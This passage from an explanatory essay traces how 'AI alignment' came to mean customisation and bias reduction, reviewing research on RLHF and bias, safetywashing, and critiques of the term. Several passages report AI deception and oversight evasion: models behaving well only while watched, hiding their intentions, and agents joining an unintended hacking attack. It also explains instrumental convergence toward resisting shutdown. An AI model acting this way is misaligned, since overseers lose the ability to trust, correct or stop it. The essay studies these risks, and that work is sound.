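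The labelers also checked whether answers to customers' prompts denigrated a protected group, but too few did to show a difference between the models. A developer with an ordinary product could therefore see no insults before or after training, and learn nothing about bias from their absence.

### How abuse can fall while a gap between groups remains

Preference training normally compares answers to the same prompt. A labeler can recognize an insult by reading one of them, but a difference between groups appears only when somebody compares answers to different prompts.

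Suppose a chatbot suggests careers to equally qualified people from two groups, A and B. Before training, it insults 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. It suggests engineering to 60 percent of group A but 30 percent of group B, and office work to everyone else, whether or not it insults them. Labelers mark down the insults but accept either job, since both look reasonable in a single answer. The reward model therefore learns to score every abusive answer −2 and every polite answer 0, whatever the job.

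If training finds the best possible balance between the reward and RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, the new probability of each answer is

P_new = P_start · e^(r/β) / Z

where r is the reward, β is the strictness of the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. With β = 1, training multiplies the weight of each abusive answer by e^(−2), or about 0.135, and leaves the weight of each polite one alone. For group A, the abusive share falls from 0.10 to 0.0135. The total is now 0.9135, so dividing by it gives 1.5 percent.

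| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive answers | 10% | 1.5% | 20% | 3.3% |
| Suggestions of engineering | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |

Abuse falls by more than 80 percent in both groups, but the gap in job suggestions is still 30 percentage points. Rewarding engineering suggestions equally for everyone would not close the gap, because a bonus of 1.25 points would raise group B's share of these suggestions from 30 to 60 percent but also group A's from 60 to 84 percent. The reward would have to differ between the two groups for the same suggestion, and labelers would have no reason to score it that way unless somebody had first noticed the gap.

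In real training, a network that learns to be polite may also change its job suggestions, in either direction, and stereotypes affect real reward models' scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models and preference-trained language models, and examined five of the reward models closely. One test used 2,123 pairs of continuations, one fitting a stereotype and the other contradicting it. Leading reward models gave higher scores to the continuation that contradicted the stereotype for race and religion, but to the one that fit it for gender and profession. These tendencies can cancel out, so a reward model with an average bias near zero may still be strongly biased in particular areas.

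If groups A and B were men and women, training with such a reward model could widen the gap in job suggestions while reducing the insults. Choosing a reward model that ranks highly on the standard benchmark would not reliably prevent this. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that those with higher benchmark scores tended to be better at avoiding racial stereotypes (correlation 0.56) and religious ones (0.52), but not gender stereotypes (−0.37). On a separate safety test, four of the five reward models were least accurate at recognizing the safe answer in cases involving discrimination. Two of them got 76 percent of those cases right, compared with more than 90 percent for hazardous information.

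### Asking large models to avoid bias

The best evidence for the claim in the Berlin talk came out two months before it. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, at various points between 50 and 1,000 steps of RLHF.

One test was the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab on Uber and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. The bias score counts only answers that pick somebody, and ranges from −1 if they all contradict a stereotype to 1 if they all follow one. After 800 steps of RLHF, the largest model scored about 0.20. Adding a request to avoid stereotypes lowered the score by about 43 percent.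 Researchers also had the model write out how to answer without bias before choosing. Together, the two changes lowered the score by about 84 percent.

More RLHF reduced the largest model's bias score in all three conditions, including the one without a request. This is evidence against the view that preference training only makes a model more polite.

In the second test, the model recommended whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and the descriptions differed only in whether the student was Black or white. After 50 steps of RLHF, the largest model was about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than a white one, even when instructed to ignore race. Without that instruction, more RLHF reduced the discrimination but never eliminated it. With the instruction, the difference disappeared at about 600 steps, and at 1,000 steps the model was 10 points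 more likely to recommend the Black student. A team that wanted equal treatment would therefore have had to measure the difference during training and decide when to stop.

More RLHF had no clear effect on the Winogender results. The researchers compared how often the model used female pronouns for each occupation with the share of its workers who are women. By changing the instruction, they could make the largest model's pronouns match employment statistics almost perfectly or be unrelated to them. They took no position on which was better. Stoppel had told her Berlin audience in 2022 that this kind of decision was political.

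Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic found that only models with at least 22 billion parameters could respond to requests to avoid bias. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold, as its title suggests. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reports that models are neither sensitive to moral differences nor able to use outside feedback on them effectively. Anthropic's experiments were also limited because the researchers did not systematically vary the wording of their requests and had no model without RLHF for comparison.

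Bias scores for gender identity, race and sexual orientation were low even without a request to avoid bias. The researchers suspected that people who had tried to provoke bad answers while collecting the training data had often chosen these subjects. If so, feedback reduced bias mainly where people had tried to provoke it, as one would expect from the career example.

### Whose opinions the trained models express

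The people who give feedback may also affect which views a model expresses. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it. For each question, the score was

match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

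where N is the number of possible answers and W is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. Suppose there are four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everybody in a group chooses the first and the model always chooses the second, W is 1 and the match is 0.67. If the model always chooses the last, the match is 0.

On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Human feedback seemed to make the mismatch worse. OpenAI's davinci, which had no such training, matched very conservative and very liberal Americans about equally well, with scores of 0.772 and 0.768. For text-davinci-003, a later model trained with human feedback, the scores were 0.661 and 0.711, a drop about twice as large for very conservative Americans as for very liberal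 ones. One reason for the general decline is that text-davinci-003 tended to give a single dominant answer where real people disagree; for example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent.

The models trained with feedback were also closer to the views of educated and wealthy people. This fits the makeup of InstructGPT's labelers, of whom about 89 percent had a university degree and none were 65 or older, according to Ouyang and colleagues. But the labelers can't explain everything, because all nine models, including those never trained with human feedback, represented people over 65 poorly. The davinci models may also differ in ways other than feedback.

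Santurkar and colleagues used "alignment" to mean how closely a model's answers match those of a particular group. A model can't be made more aligned in general in this sense, because a better match with Democrats on abortion may be a worse match with Republicans. Expressing one group's opinions is also different from treating another group worse. Santurkar and colleagues did not argue that a model should copy the public, which would include copying racist views.

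### Open and hidden prejudice

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues also tested text-davinci-003 in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), a study of racial prejudice in 12 models. They gave the models short texts in either African American English or Standardized American English. Some of the texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated the speaker with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". No prompt in these tests mentioned race. In a separate test, the researchers asked openly about African Americans.

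They compared GPT-3, trained without human feedback, with text-davinci-003, and rated the words each model associated with African Americans from −2, very negative, to 2, very positive. When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When only the dialect differed, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. Human feedback apparently made the open stereotypes much more positive and left the hidden ones about as negative as before.

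The hidden prejudice also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written, the models convicted 68.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of the others. When they had to sentence a murderer to life or death, they chose death for 27.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 22.8 percent of the others. These averages show that the prejudice can do harm, but they don't show that human feedback caused it, because only two of the 12 models had received any.

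Hofmann and colleagues pointed out that common preference data sets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. They worried that developers would test for open racism, see it decline and conclude that they had solved the problem. They also wrote that models trained with feedback show stronger hidden prejudice, but they found no significant increase when they compared the two OpenAI models directly. The gap between open and hidden prejudice widened mostly because open prejudice declined.

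GPT-3 and text-davinci-003 are separate products, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) instead trained models themselves and tested them before and after. They applied three kinds of preference training to Meta's Llama 3 8B and one kind to a model from the French company Mistral. Associations with openly named racial groups changed noticeably, but associations with dialect hardly changed, whichever method they used. They also had another model translate about 75,000 training examples into African American English, but the overall pattern remained.

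Barnhart and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, so full training might have changed more. They also acknowledged that their data covered harmlessness in general and couldn't be expected to remove dialect prejudice completely. Their experiment is good evidence that general harmlessness data doesn't solve dialect prejudice, but it doesn't rule out that better data could.

Another experiment found that post-training can make one kind of hidden bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 before and after Meta's post-training. Some prompts asked openly whether the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver". Others asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with "revolver" and "wallet". An unbiased model should score near 0 percent on the open questions, because it rejects the association,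 and near 50 percent on the matching task, because it pairs the words at random. Post-training reduced the score on the open questions from 49.6 to 8.1 percent but raised it on the matching task from 64.1 to 91.4 percent.

Sun and colleagues found a likely reason inside a smaller Llama 3 model. After post-training, the model represented "black" and "white" in the matching task more as colors than as races, so it apparently did not apply what it had learned about avoiding racism. When they replaced its internal representation of the two words with one from a prompt clearly about race, the bias score fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent.

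The matching task is weaker evidence of discrimination than the dialect tests. If the model interprets "black" as a color, some of the result may come from the color's use as a symbol for bad things. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the larger model scored 38.5 percent, a lean in the opposite direction. A company that screens job applications sees names much more often than color words on their own. But applicants also write in their own dialect, and the evidence of hidden prejudice is stronger for dialect.

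*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) tracked bias in two even smaller Llama models during alignment training. Explicit bias declined, almost to zero in the larger model, while implicit bias stayed roughly stable. Implicit bias had risen in the experiment with color words, so alignment training does not always increase it. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reviews this research and credits RLHF and related training with reducing overt toxicity, but describes their effect on bias as poorly understood. Most of the models in these newer experiments date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

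### Preferred models and capable models

Companies often cite people's preference for a model's answers as evidence that the model is aligned. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, examined what such preferences measure. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by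 each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Test | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- |
| MT-Bench (answer quality, rated by a language model) | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena (people vote between two answers) | 0.62 |
| BBQ, when the text doesn't contain the answer | −0.37 |
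| CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Discrim-Eval (decisions such as loans and scholarships) | 0.33 |
| BBQ, when the text contains the answer | 0.77 |

The first two tests are common measures of alignment with human preferences. The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the alignment tests correlated with general ability about as strongly as the ability tests did with each other. This makes sense, since people like correct and useful answers. It also means a company could raise its alignment scores just by training a larger model.

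Most of the bias tests correlated only weakly with capability, so developers can't expect bias to disappear as models improve. The version of BBQ that supplies the answer is an exception because it mainly tests reading, though Google DeepMind had cited it as a measure of safety, according to Ren and colleagues. They also found that more capable chat models were more sycophantic (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and avoiding sycophancy), which fits Steinhardt's warning.

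These are correlations across different models, and they don't show what preference training does to any one of them. Training can make people prefer a model that is no larger or more knowledgeable. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, but it was no less biased on either benchmark. It is therefore reasonable to call a model aligned because people prefer it, if "aligned" means that it follows instructions. But a developer can learn little about bias from that preference, and nothing about whether people could correct or stop a far more capable system.

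### Which claims the talks could have supported

In April 2023, Staples and Liubimov could have cited Anthropic's experiments to support the limited claim that RLHF reduces some measured bias in very large models, especially when the prompt asks for unbiased answers. Their own demonstration used a small model and feedback about detail, so it could not have supported even this claim. None of the experiments tested whether training a model on a company's own needs also reduces bias, as their slide suggested.

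A claim of less toxic output is easier to defend, provided that the developer tests the model the way people will use it. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output, so a company could expect some benefit if it put that request in every prompt, but not if it left the request out. If users ask for abusive output, the company might get more toxic responses than it would with GPT-3.

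Speakers could also have said that preference training makes models less likely to express open prejudice about a group named in the prompt. The later experiments support that claim well. To claim less bias in general, a developer would have to decide which differences between groups matter, collect preferences that address them, and compare the finished model's answers across those groups. Liubimov's caution in Berlin that removing bias may take extra labeled data fits this evidence better than the slide did.

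## How scholars and critics have classified and judged the uses of the word

Developers who talked about alignment often didn't specify whose preferences or which biases they meant, and researchers often left out similar details. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. By their count, 79 percent neither defined nor described values.

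The researchers started from four influential papers, including the one by Askell and colleagues and the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two of the five then read each remaining paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it treated values as measurable and whose values it meant.

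| Finding | Share of the 94 papers |
| --- | --- |
| Did not identify which people's values | 91% |
| Treated values as measurable | 90% |
| Used utility maximization, which sums up what people want in one score and makes it as high as possible | 87% |
| Used preferences in place of values | 82% |
| Did not define or describe values | 79% |
| Based values on principles | 9% |

Preferences and values can be quite different. A labeler who picks the politer of two answers shows a preference, but may value kindness, dislike swearing or just be in a hurry. Smart and colleagues object that researchers adopted the practice of substituting preferences for values from economics without considering alternatives. They also found researchers replacing human raters with language models because people are slow and expensive, so some studies used no human responses.

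Some of these percentages partly reflect how the researchers chose their sample. All four starting papers are about training on people's preferences, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. The readers also disagreed fairly often. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of about 85 percent, but their figures for individual questions average about 70 percent. Two readers agreed 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined values.

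A paper can define alignment without defining values. The InstructGPT paper defined alignment by the user's intentions and acknowledged that its model followed the preferences of a particular group. Some researchers had a reason for setting values aside. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper whose authors assumed they could prevent catastrophic behavior in a superhuman model without first solving "hard philosophical questions of human values". This is reasonable if the aim is to keep an AI from seizing power, which almost everybody opposes. It would be a poor reason to set values aside in work on bias, where people disagree about which differences between groups are unfair.

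### Company documents and research topics

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched companies' public documents for answers to ten questions about how they align their models. The audit covered OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Chalkidis wanted to know which goals the companies chose, who chose them, what happened when the goals conflicted, and how the companies collected and used people's judgments.

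All six families had roughly the same goals, which Chalkidis summarized as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Harmlessness included avoiding bias, along with avoiding toxic language, violent content, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. This grouping is partly Chalkidis's own, since Alibaba's guidelines for Qwen 2.5, for example, listed "debiasing" separately from harmlessness. Still, a speaker who relied on these documents would have found bias as one item in a long list, much as in Askell and colleagues' original account.

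The list of what the three goals cover doesn't include whether people can correct or stop a model. The audit concentrated on training with human feedback, so the companies may have discussed such control elsewhere.

For half of the model families, Chalkidis found no statement of who had chosen the goals, and concluded that the development teams had most likely chosen them on their companies' behalf. The companies rarely explained what should happen when goals conflicted, although Meta told the people writing example answers for Llama 2 to put harmlessness before helpfulness if a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. Most of the detail came from early papers, while documents for newer models focused on test results and new abilities.

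Chalkidis also found that only two of the companies, Anthropic and Alibaba, claimed to represent "human values". AWS's course for developers called its lesson on the subject "Aligning models with human values", which was a larger claim than most of the companies building the models made.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five AI companies and six American universities. They identified 1,178 about safety and reliability, then used an OpenAI model to assign each of these to one of eight categories using its title and abstract.

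Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly focused on alignment and testing models, while attention to bias had declined. They wrote that research on ethics and bias now gets attention only from academics. That claim is too strong for the period as a whole, which includes Anthropic's experiments on BBQ and law-school admissions. Strauss and colleagues also found that only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-risk areas of actual use, such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

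The categories make it hard to tell what kind of alignment research was growing. "Alignment" included research on making models functional, helpful and harmless, but also research on deception and power-seeking, so both a better shopping assistant and a study of AI takeover would count. Each paper could belong to only one category, so a paper that trained a model with human feedback and then tested it for bias might not count as bias research. The InstructGPT paper is an example, but Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data was missing it and had only OpenAI's shorter announcement, without a citation count.

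None of these studies sampled conference talks, tutorials or courses, so their percentages don't measure how often developers heard about customization or bias. The studies do show that there was no clear research definition for speakers to blur for a general audience. The major companies also didn't present alignment mainly as bias reduction, so a speaker who did would have been emphasizing one part of what the companies wrote.

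### Instructions for an empty word

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word that can unite different groups because it has no fixed content and each group supplies its own. For instance, people who want opposite policies can all vote for a candidate who promises "change" without specifying it. Similarly, few people object to aligning AI with human values, though they disagree about which values those should be.

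A company that collects training data must decide what to ask its labelers. If it is training a careers chatbot, for example, it might ask them to compare pairs of answers. Kirk and colleagues divided the decision about what to ask into two parts. The company can name a broad goal or a specific one, and it can define the goal or let the labelers interpret it.

| | Labelers interpret the goal | The company defines the goal |
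| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad goal | "Which answer is better?" | "Which answer is better?", with a guide to good careers advice |
| Specific goal | "Which answer is less biased?" | "Which answer is less biased?", with a rule against guessing interests from a person's sex |

Anthropic once named helpfulness and harmlessness as goals but mostly let its crowdworkers decide what the words meant. OpenAI, by contrast, gave reviewers of ChatGPT's answers detailed guidelines on political bias. Kirk and colleagues held that the best approach depends on the purpose. A team should leave people room to interpret the goal if it wants to learn how they disagree, but should define the goal and treat disagreement as error if it wants to apply one rule consistently.

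An open question isn't automatically more democratic. If a few dozen American crowdworkers decide what "better" means, their opinions still shape the model, and their influence may be harder to notice because nobody wrote those opinions down.

The framework covers what labelers should judge but not which answers they see together, so they could miss a gap between groups even when following the most precise instruction in the table.

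### Competence, duration and audience

IBM researchers, some of whom had worked on the chatbot for the company's conduct rules, thought that aligning models with generic values was too limited. Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, sorted kinds of alignment along three dimensions:

- Competence is what developers are teaching the model: knowledge, a skill or a way of behaving.
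- Transience is how long or how widely the lesson applies. "Semantic" alignment holds everywhere, like a rule against stealing. "Episodic" alignment depends on time or context, like an employer's rule that staff need a manager's approval before booking a flight.
- Audience is whom the model is for. It can be one person, a small group, a community or everybody.

They thought most research dealt with only one combination, teaching behavior that should hold everywhere and for everybody. The other combinations may need different techniques. For example, models often learn knowledge best from many questions and answers about a text, and behavior from people's preferences along with scenarios. A rule that depends on context may need a small add-on that the developer can switch in while the model is running. This advice is useful for a company that would otherwise use more RLHF for every problem.

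Varshney and colleagues' main example was a mental health counseling system for the United States and China. They suggested the American version might focus on the individual and adapt quickly to new practices, while the Chinese version might emphasize family and social harmony. These are very broad generalizations. A Chinese user might want counseling because of a family conflict, and a system that had learned to favor the family's view could serve that person badly. It would be better to ask whether the system is for the individual or the community, as Varshney and colleagues' own audience dimension suggests.

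Varshney and colleagues also quoted the researcher Lipton's joke that alignment is now defined so broadly that the entire history of technology counts as alignment research. The joke applies to their own scheme too. Christiano's definition separated what an AI is trying to do from what it can do. If teaching a model facts and skills also counts as alignment, that distinction disappears, and nearly any improvement to a product qualifies.

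Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, kept the distinction by asking what somebody wants to align and with what. They identified three ideals. "Task reliability" means that a system does what its developers or users want, which covers instruction following and most customization. "Takeover avoidance" is close to the control meaning. "Social judiciousness" means that AI doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society. This includes reducing bias, but also addressing problems such as addiction, polarization and the concentration of power.

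Social judiciousness applies alignment to a system in use, together with the people and institutions around it, so a test of the model alone may miss the problem. Jha and colleagues used the example of facial recognition that works poorly for people with darker skin. More varied training photographs might make it accurate for everybody. But if police use the technology against those same people, greater accuracy could increase the harm to them even as it reduces measured bias.

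### A target that people dispute

Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (November 2026) that alignment isn't well defined because it presumes a stable set of human intentions or values. Values vary between people and change over time, and AI systems may help to change them. If daily users of AI agents become more accepting of agents acting independently, for instance, the same behavior might count as misaligned one year and aligned a few years later.

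Großmann also warned against inferring misalignment from bad results. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, just as its developers wished. If transformers later did great harm, a critic judging by results would have to call the earlier system misaligned, although nobody could have foreseen the harm. Großmann therefore wanted people to set the target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time.

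Großmann gave debiasing as one example of a disputed target. In a well-known 2016 experiment, researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from a model of word meanings but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Most people would probably agree with both choices, but someone had to make them, and other cases are harder. A team that promises an unbiased model without listing such choices leaves most of the meaning of "unbiased" undefined.

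These arguments show that "aligned" is incomplete without a target, much as "compatible" is incomplete until we know with what. Developers may still be able to specify a target, and Großmann accepted that they can for narrow tasks, for example by limiting an agent to approved actions. By this reasoning, fitting a chatbot to a company's written rules is easier to define than aligning it with humanity. Großmann's claim that alignment is unsolvable relies partly on proofs that no general method can check every possible system in every situation. Those proofs don't prevent a company from testing its chatbot on a few thousand likely questions.

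Finally, Großmann argued that even aligned systems can be harmful together, because agents that behave well alone may behave differently in groups or overwhelm institutions designed for people. Großmann preferred to treat alignment as a continuing process. McKinlay and colleagues (2025) reached the same view in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* after reviewing 172 articles. On this view, the AWS course was wrong to let developers declare a model "human-aligned" once it passed a threshold, and Snorkel AI's phrase "the forever stage" is more accurate.

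### The complaint that the word lost its purpose

David Krueger, who helped start the British government's AI safety institute as a research director, has written two posts about how words for preventing catastrophe changed meaning. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he applied the word "dilution" to "AI safety" rather than "alignment". By his account, people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 and deliberately let it include problems like self-driving car crashes, because the broader subject seemed more respectable. Some later began saying "AI existential safety" to recover the original meaning.

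"Alignment" was supposed to be more specific than "safety". In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explained that it referred to making an AI want what people want, so that they could safely delegate to it. GPT-3 made this a practical problem because it could do many tasks but didn't follow instructions. Alignment techniques got it to follow them, and researchers began using the word for getting language models to do what people want.

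Like Christiano's definition, the older meaning is about what an AI is trying to do, not how well it does it. If "aligned" describes only the behavior people have seen, the word also applies to a system that behaves well during testing while waiting for a chance to do something different.

Krueger listed several confusions that follow, and he thought they all make the situation look safer than it is. People say a model is aligned when they mean it seems aligned to them. They talk as if alignment were complete even though every model still misbehaves sometimes, and they assume current methods will work on far more capable systems.

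Krueger also criticized researchers who share his worries about extinction. Many of them, he wrote, treat solving alignment as the same thing as preventing disaster. But an AI could be perfectly aligned with a company that cares only about profit, or with a small group planning a coup. He therefore thought that both these researchers and people building products had come to use "alignment" too broadly.

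*What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, from the same community, also notes the change. It prefers "alignment" to "safety" but says "alignment" is "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and might soon need replacing. The treadmill image suggests that a new word would only postpone the problem, because other people would adopt it and change its meaning too.

It is hard to blame developers for using "alignment" to mean customization and bias reduction. Before most of them encountered the word, Christiano had dropped the reference to superintelligence, and Askell and colleagues had included bias and offensive language. The word's ordinary meaning, agreement between two things, also covers a chatbot that matches a company's house style.

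Researchers also had a practical reason for concentrating on behavior. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have. Much of the research therefore uses a working definition of alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This definition sensibly describes what researchers can currently study, but it doesn't address Krueger's worry about a system that behaves well only while being watched.

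Steinhardt offers another reply, arguing that some present failures share causes with the ones people fear. If he is right, work on today's models can still serve the original purpose, even when the people doing it have a narrower one in mind. But that depends on which failures they study. Studying why a model deceives its raters is much more relevant to loss of control than training a model to include code in every answer, although speakers have called both alignment.

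The history supports Krueger's claim that the meaning broadened. His claim that the change made people complacent is plausible, but he offered little evidence beyond a conversation with a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thought the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

### Alignment as product development

In the 2023 Gradient essay *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Jessica Dai argued that money explained much of the change. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were preparing for superintelligence, but they also had products to sell. Dai concluded that alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise" and joked that focus groups were the original reinforcement learning with human feedback.

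Dai argues that being helpful, honest and harmless is a reasonable set of goals for a chatbot that people will pay for, but that values that would prevent a catastrophe are much harder to specify. In her view, averaging people's judgments also works better for a popular product than for resolving serious disagreements about values, and human feedback can teach a chatbot to sound good without changing its underlying tendencies. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both chose a name starting with "Mei" and made the student shy and studious.

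In the later experiments on dialect, human feedback reduced open prejudice but not hidden prejudice, which supports Dai's point about appearances. Ren and colleagues found in their work on safetywashing that scores for human preference rise with general ability, which fits her argument that these methods build better products.

Dai found it "a bit too coincidental" that the main research directions suited products so well, though she did not claim that alignment research was worthless or that its methods would never reduce concrete harms. The coincidence is a good reason for suspicion, but a profitable method can also make a system safer. The research papers also made more modest claims than her criticism might suggest. Ouyang and colleagues had conceded that improving current models does not directly solve the problems of superhuman ones. Her criticism applies better to the companies' marketing,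 which mentioned such limits less often.

Dai regarded building a product and preventing extinction as different problems. That view was easier to hold in 2023, when most products were chatbots, than it is now that companies sell agents that act on their own. Großmann describes a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face that the research organization METR investigated. AI agents recognized that the attack was unintended and took part anyway. One noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded that they should continue. Customers don't want an agent that breaks into other people's computers to finish a job, and the same behavior in a far more capable system could lead to loss of control.

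The critics disagree about which work suffered. Krueger worried that product work was obscuring the danger of catastrophe. Strauss and colleagues blamed commercial incentives too, but also thought a philosophy concerned with extinction had drawn companies away from bias and other present harms. Their data can't settle this disagreement, because their alignment category combines product work with research on power-seeking.

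### The case for keeping a broad word

A broad word can attract people who would have ignored a narrow one. Krueger's own account offers some support for this. The researchers who broadened "AI safety" wanted to make the field more legitimate, and he thought they had partly succeeded. When he joined the British institute, his fellow research director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. Krueger gave this as an example of dilution, but it also shows two people with different concerns helping to lead the same institution.

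Shared methods are another benefit. Jha and colleagues agreed that removing harmful material from training data could help with both bias and loss of control without making a model much less useful. Independent testing could also serve several purposes. Someone who learned to collect preferences to improve a chatbot's tone would already have some of the skills needed to study how models mislead their raters.

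Jha and colleagues still thought the purposes conflict too often for one word to cover them safely. Making a model less likely to invent facts reduces misinformation, for example, but might also make a deceptive model better at planning. The benefit is clear, but the harm is speculative, and they listed the size of the effect as a question for future research. They had better evidence from OpenAI's work on models that write out their reasoning. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable can teach it to hide its intentions, so an apparent improvement may make the model harder to supervise.

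Using "alignment" broadly can also attract opponents. Krueger wrote that racial and gender bias were major targets of early alignment and safety work on language models. In his view, this made it easier for the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction as "wokeness".

Jha and colleagues cited a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, which found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly cite their own side. Roytburg and Miller wanted to unify the two communities, but Jha and colleagues considered that premature while the aims remained unclear. Citations don't capture other kinds of contact, such as sharing software or hiring each other's students, but they suggest that a common vocabulary hadn't produced much common research.

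Jha and colleagues proposed that anyone who uses "alignment" should say what they are aligning and with what. A speaker could do this in one sentence without excluding anybody. Being specific matters more in law. The EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between the different ideals, and Jha and colleagues warned that an auditor might test whether a model can copy itself when the real concern was bias, or the reverse.

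## Surveys of what practitioners knew and prioritized

If developers and researchers had learned about alignment mainly as customization or bias reduction, many would know the word but not the arguments about loss of control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found roughly this pattern among AI experts, although other explanations are possible.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers in a fellowship program in Cambridge, England. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 9 percent worked on AI safety, and 16 percent (at most 18 people) worked in industry. Field did not separate industry respondents who build products on existing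 models from those who do research. The survey is therefore much better evidence about researchers than about the developers who attended the talks.

Respondents rated their familiarity with several terms on a five-point scale, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know it fairly well or well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
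| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

(The last term is the idea that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.) By Field's figures, at least 37 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, and 21 percent knew it fairly well or well. Field writes at one point that only 21 percent "had heard of" it, but this is a misstatement of the second figure.

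Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda relied on the idea of instrumental convergence, which is that systems with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI agent that sells shoes and one that looks for a malaria cure would both have a reason to acquire money and computers and to keep anyone from switching them off. The argument applies to systems that plan and pursue goals persistently, which a simple chatbot may not do.

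A developer who had taken the AWS course could honestly say they knew what alignment was. They could explain how RLHF works and how to measure toxicity. But if asked about a system that resists correction, they might suggest collecting more feedback or switching it off. Someone who knew the argument behind instrumental convergence would see that neither is sure to work, because a capable system would have a reason to give pleasing answers during training and to stop people from switching it off.

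Among Field's respondents who knew scalable oversight fairly well or well, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Some skepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research, as Field suggests, but people who already take the risk seriously are also more likely to read about it. The better-informed group had only about 25 members, and safety researchers probably made up a good part of it. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

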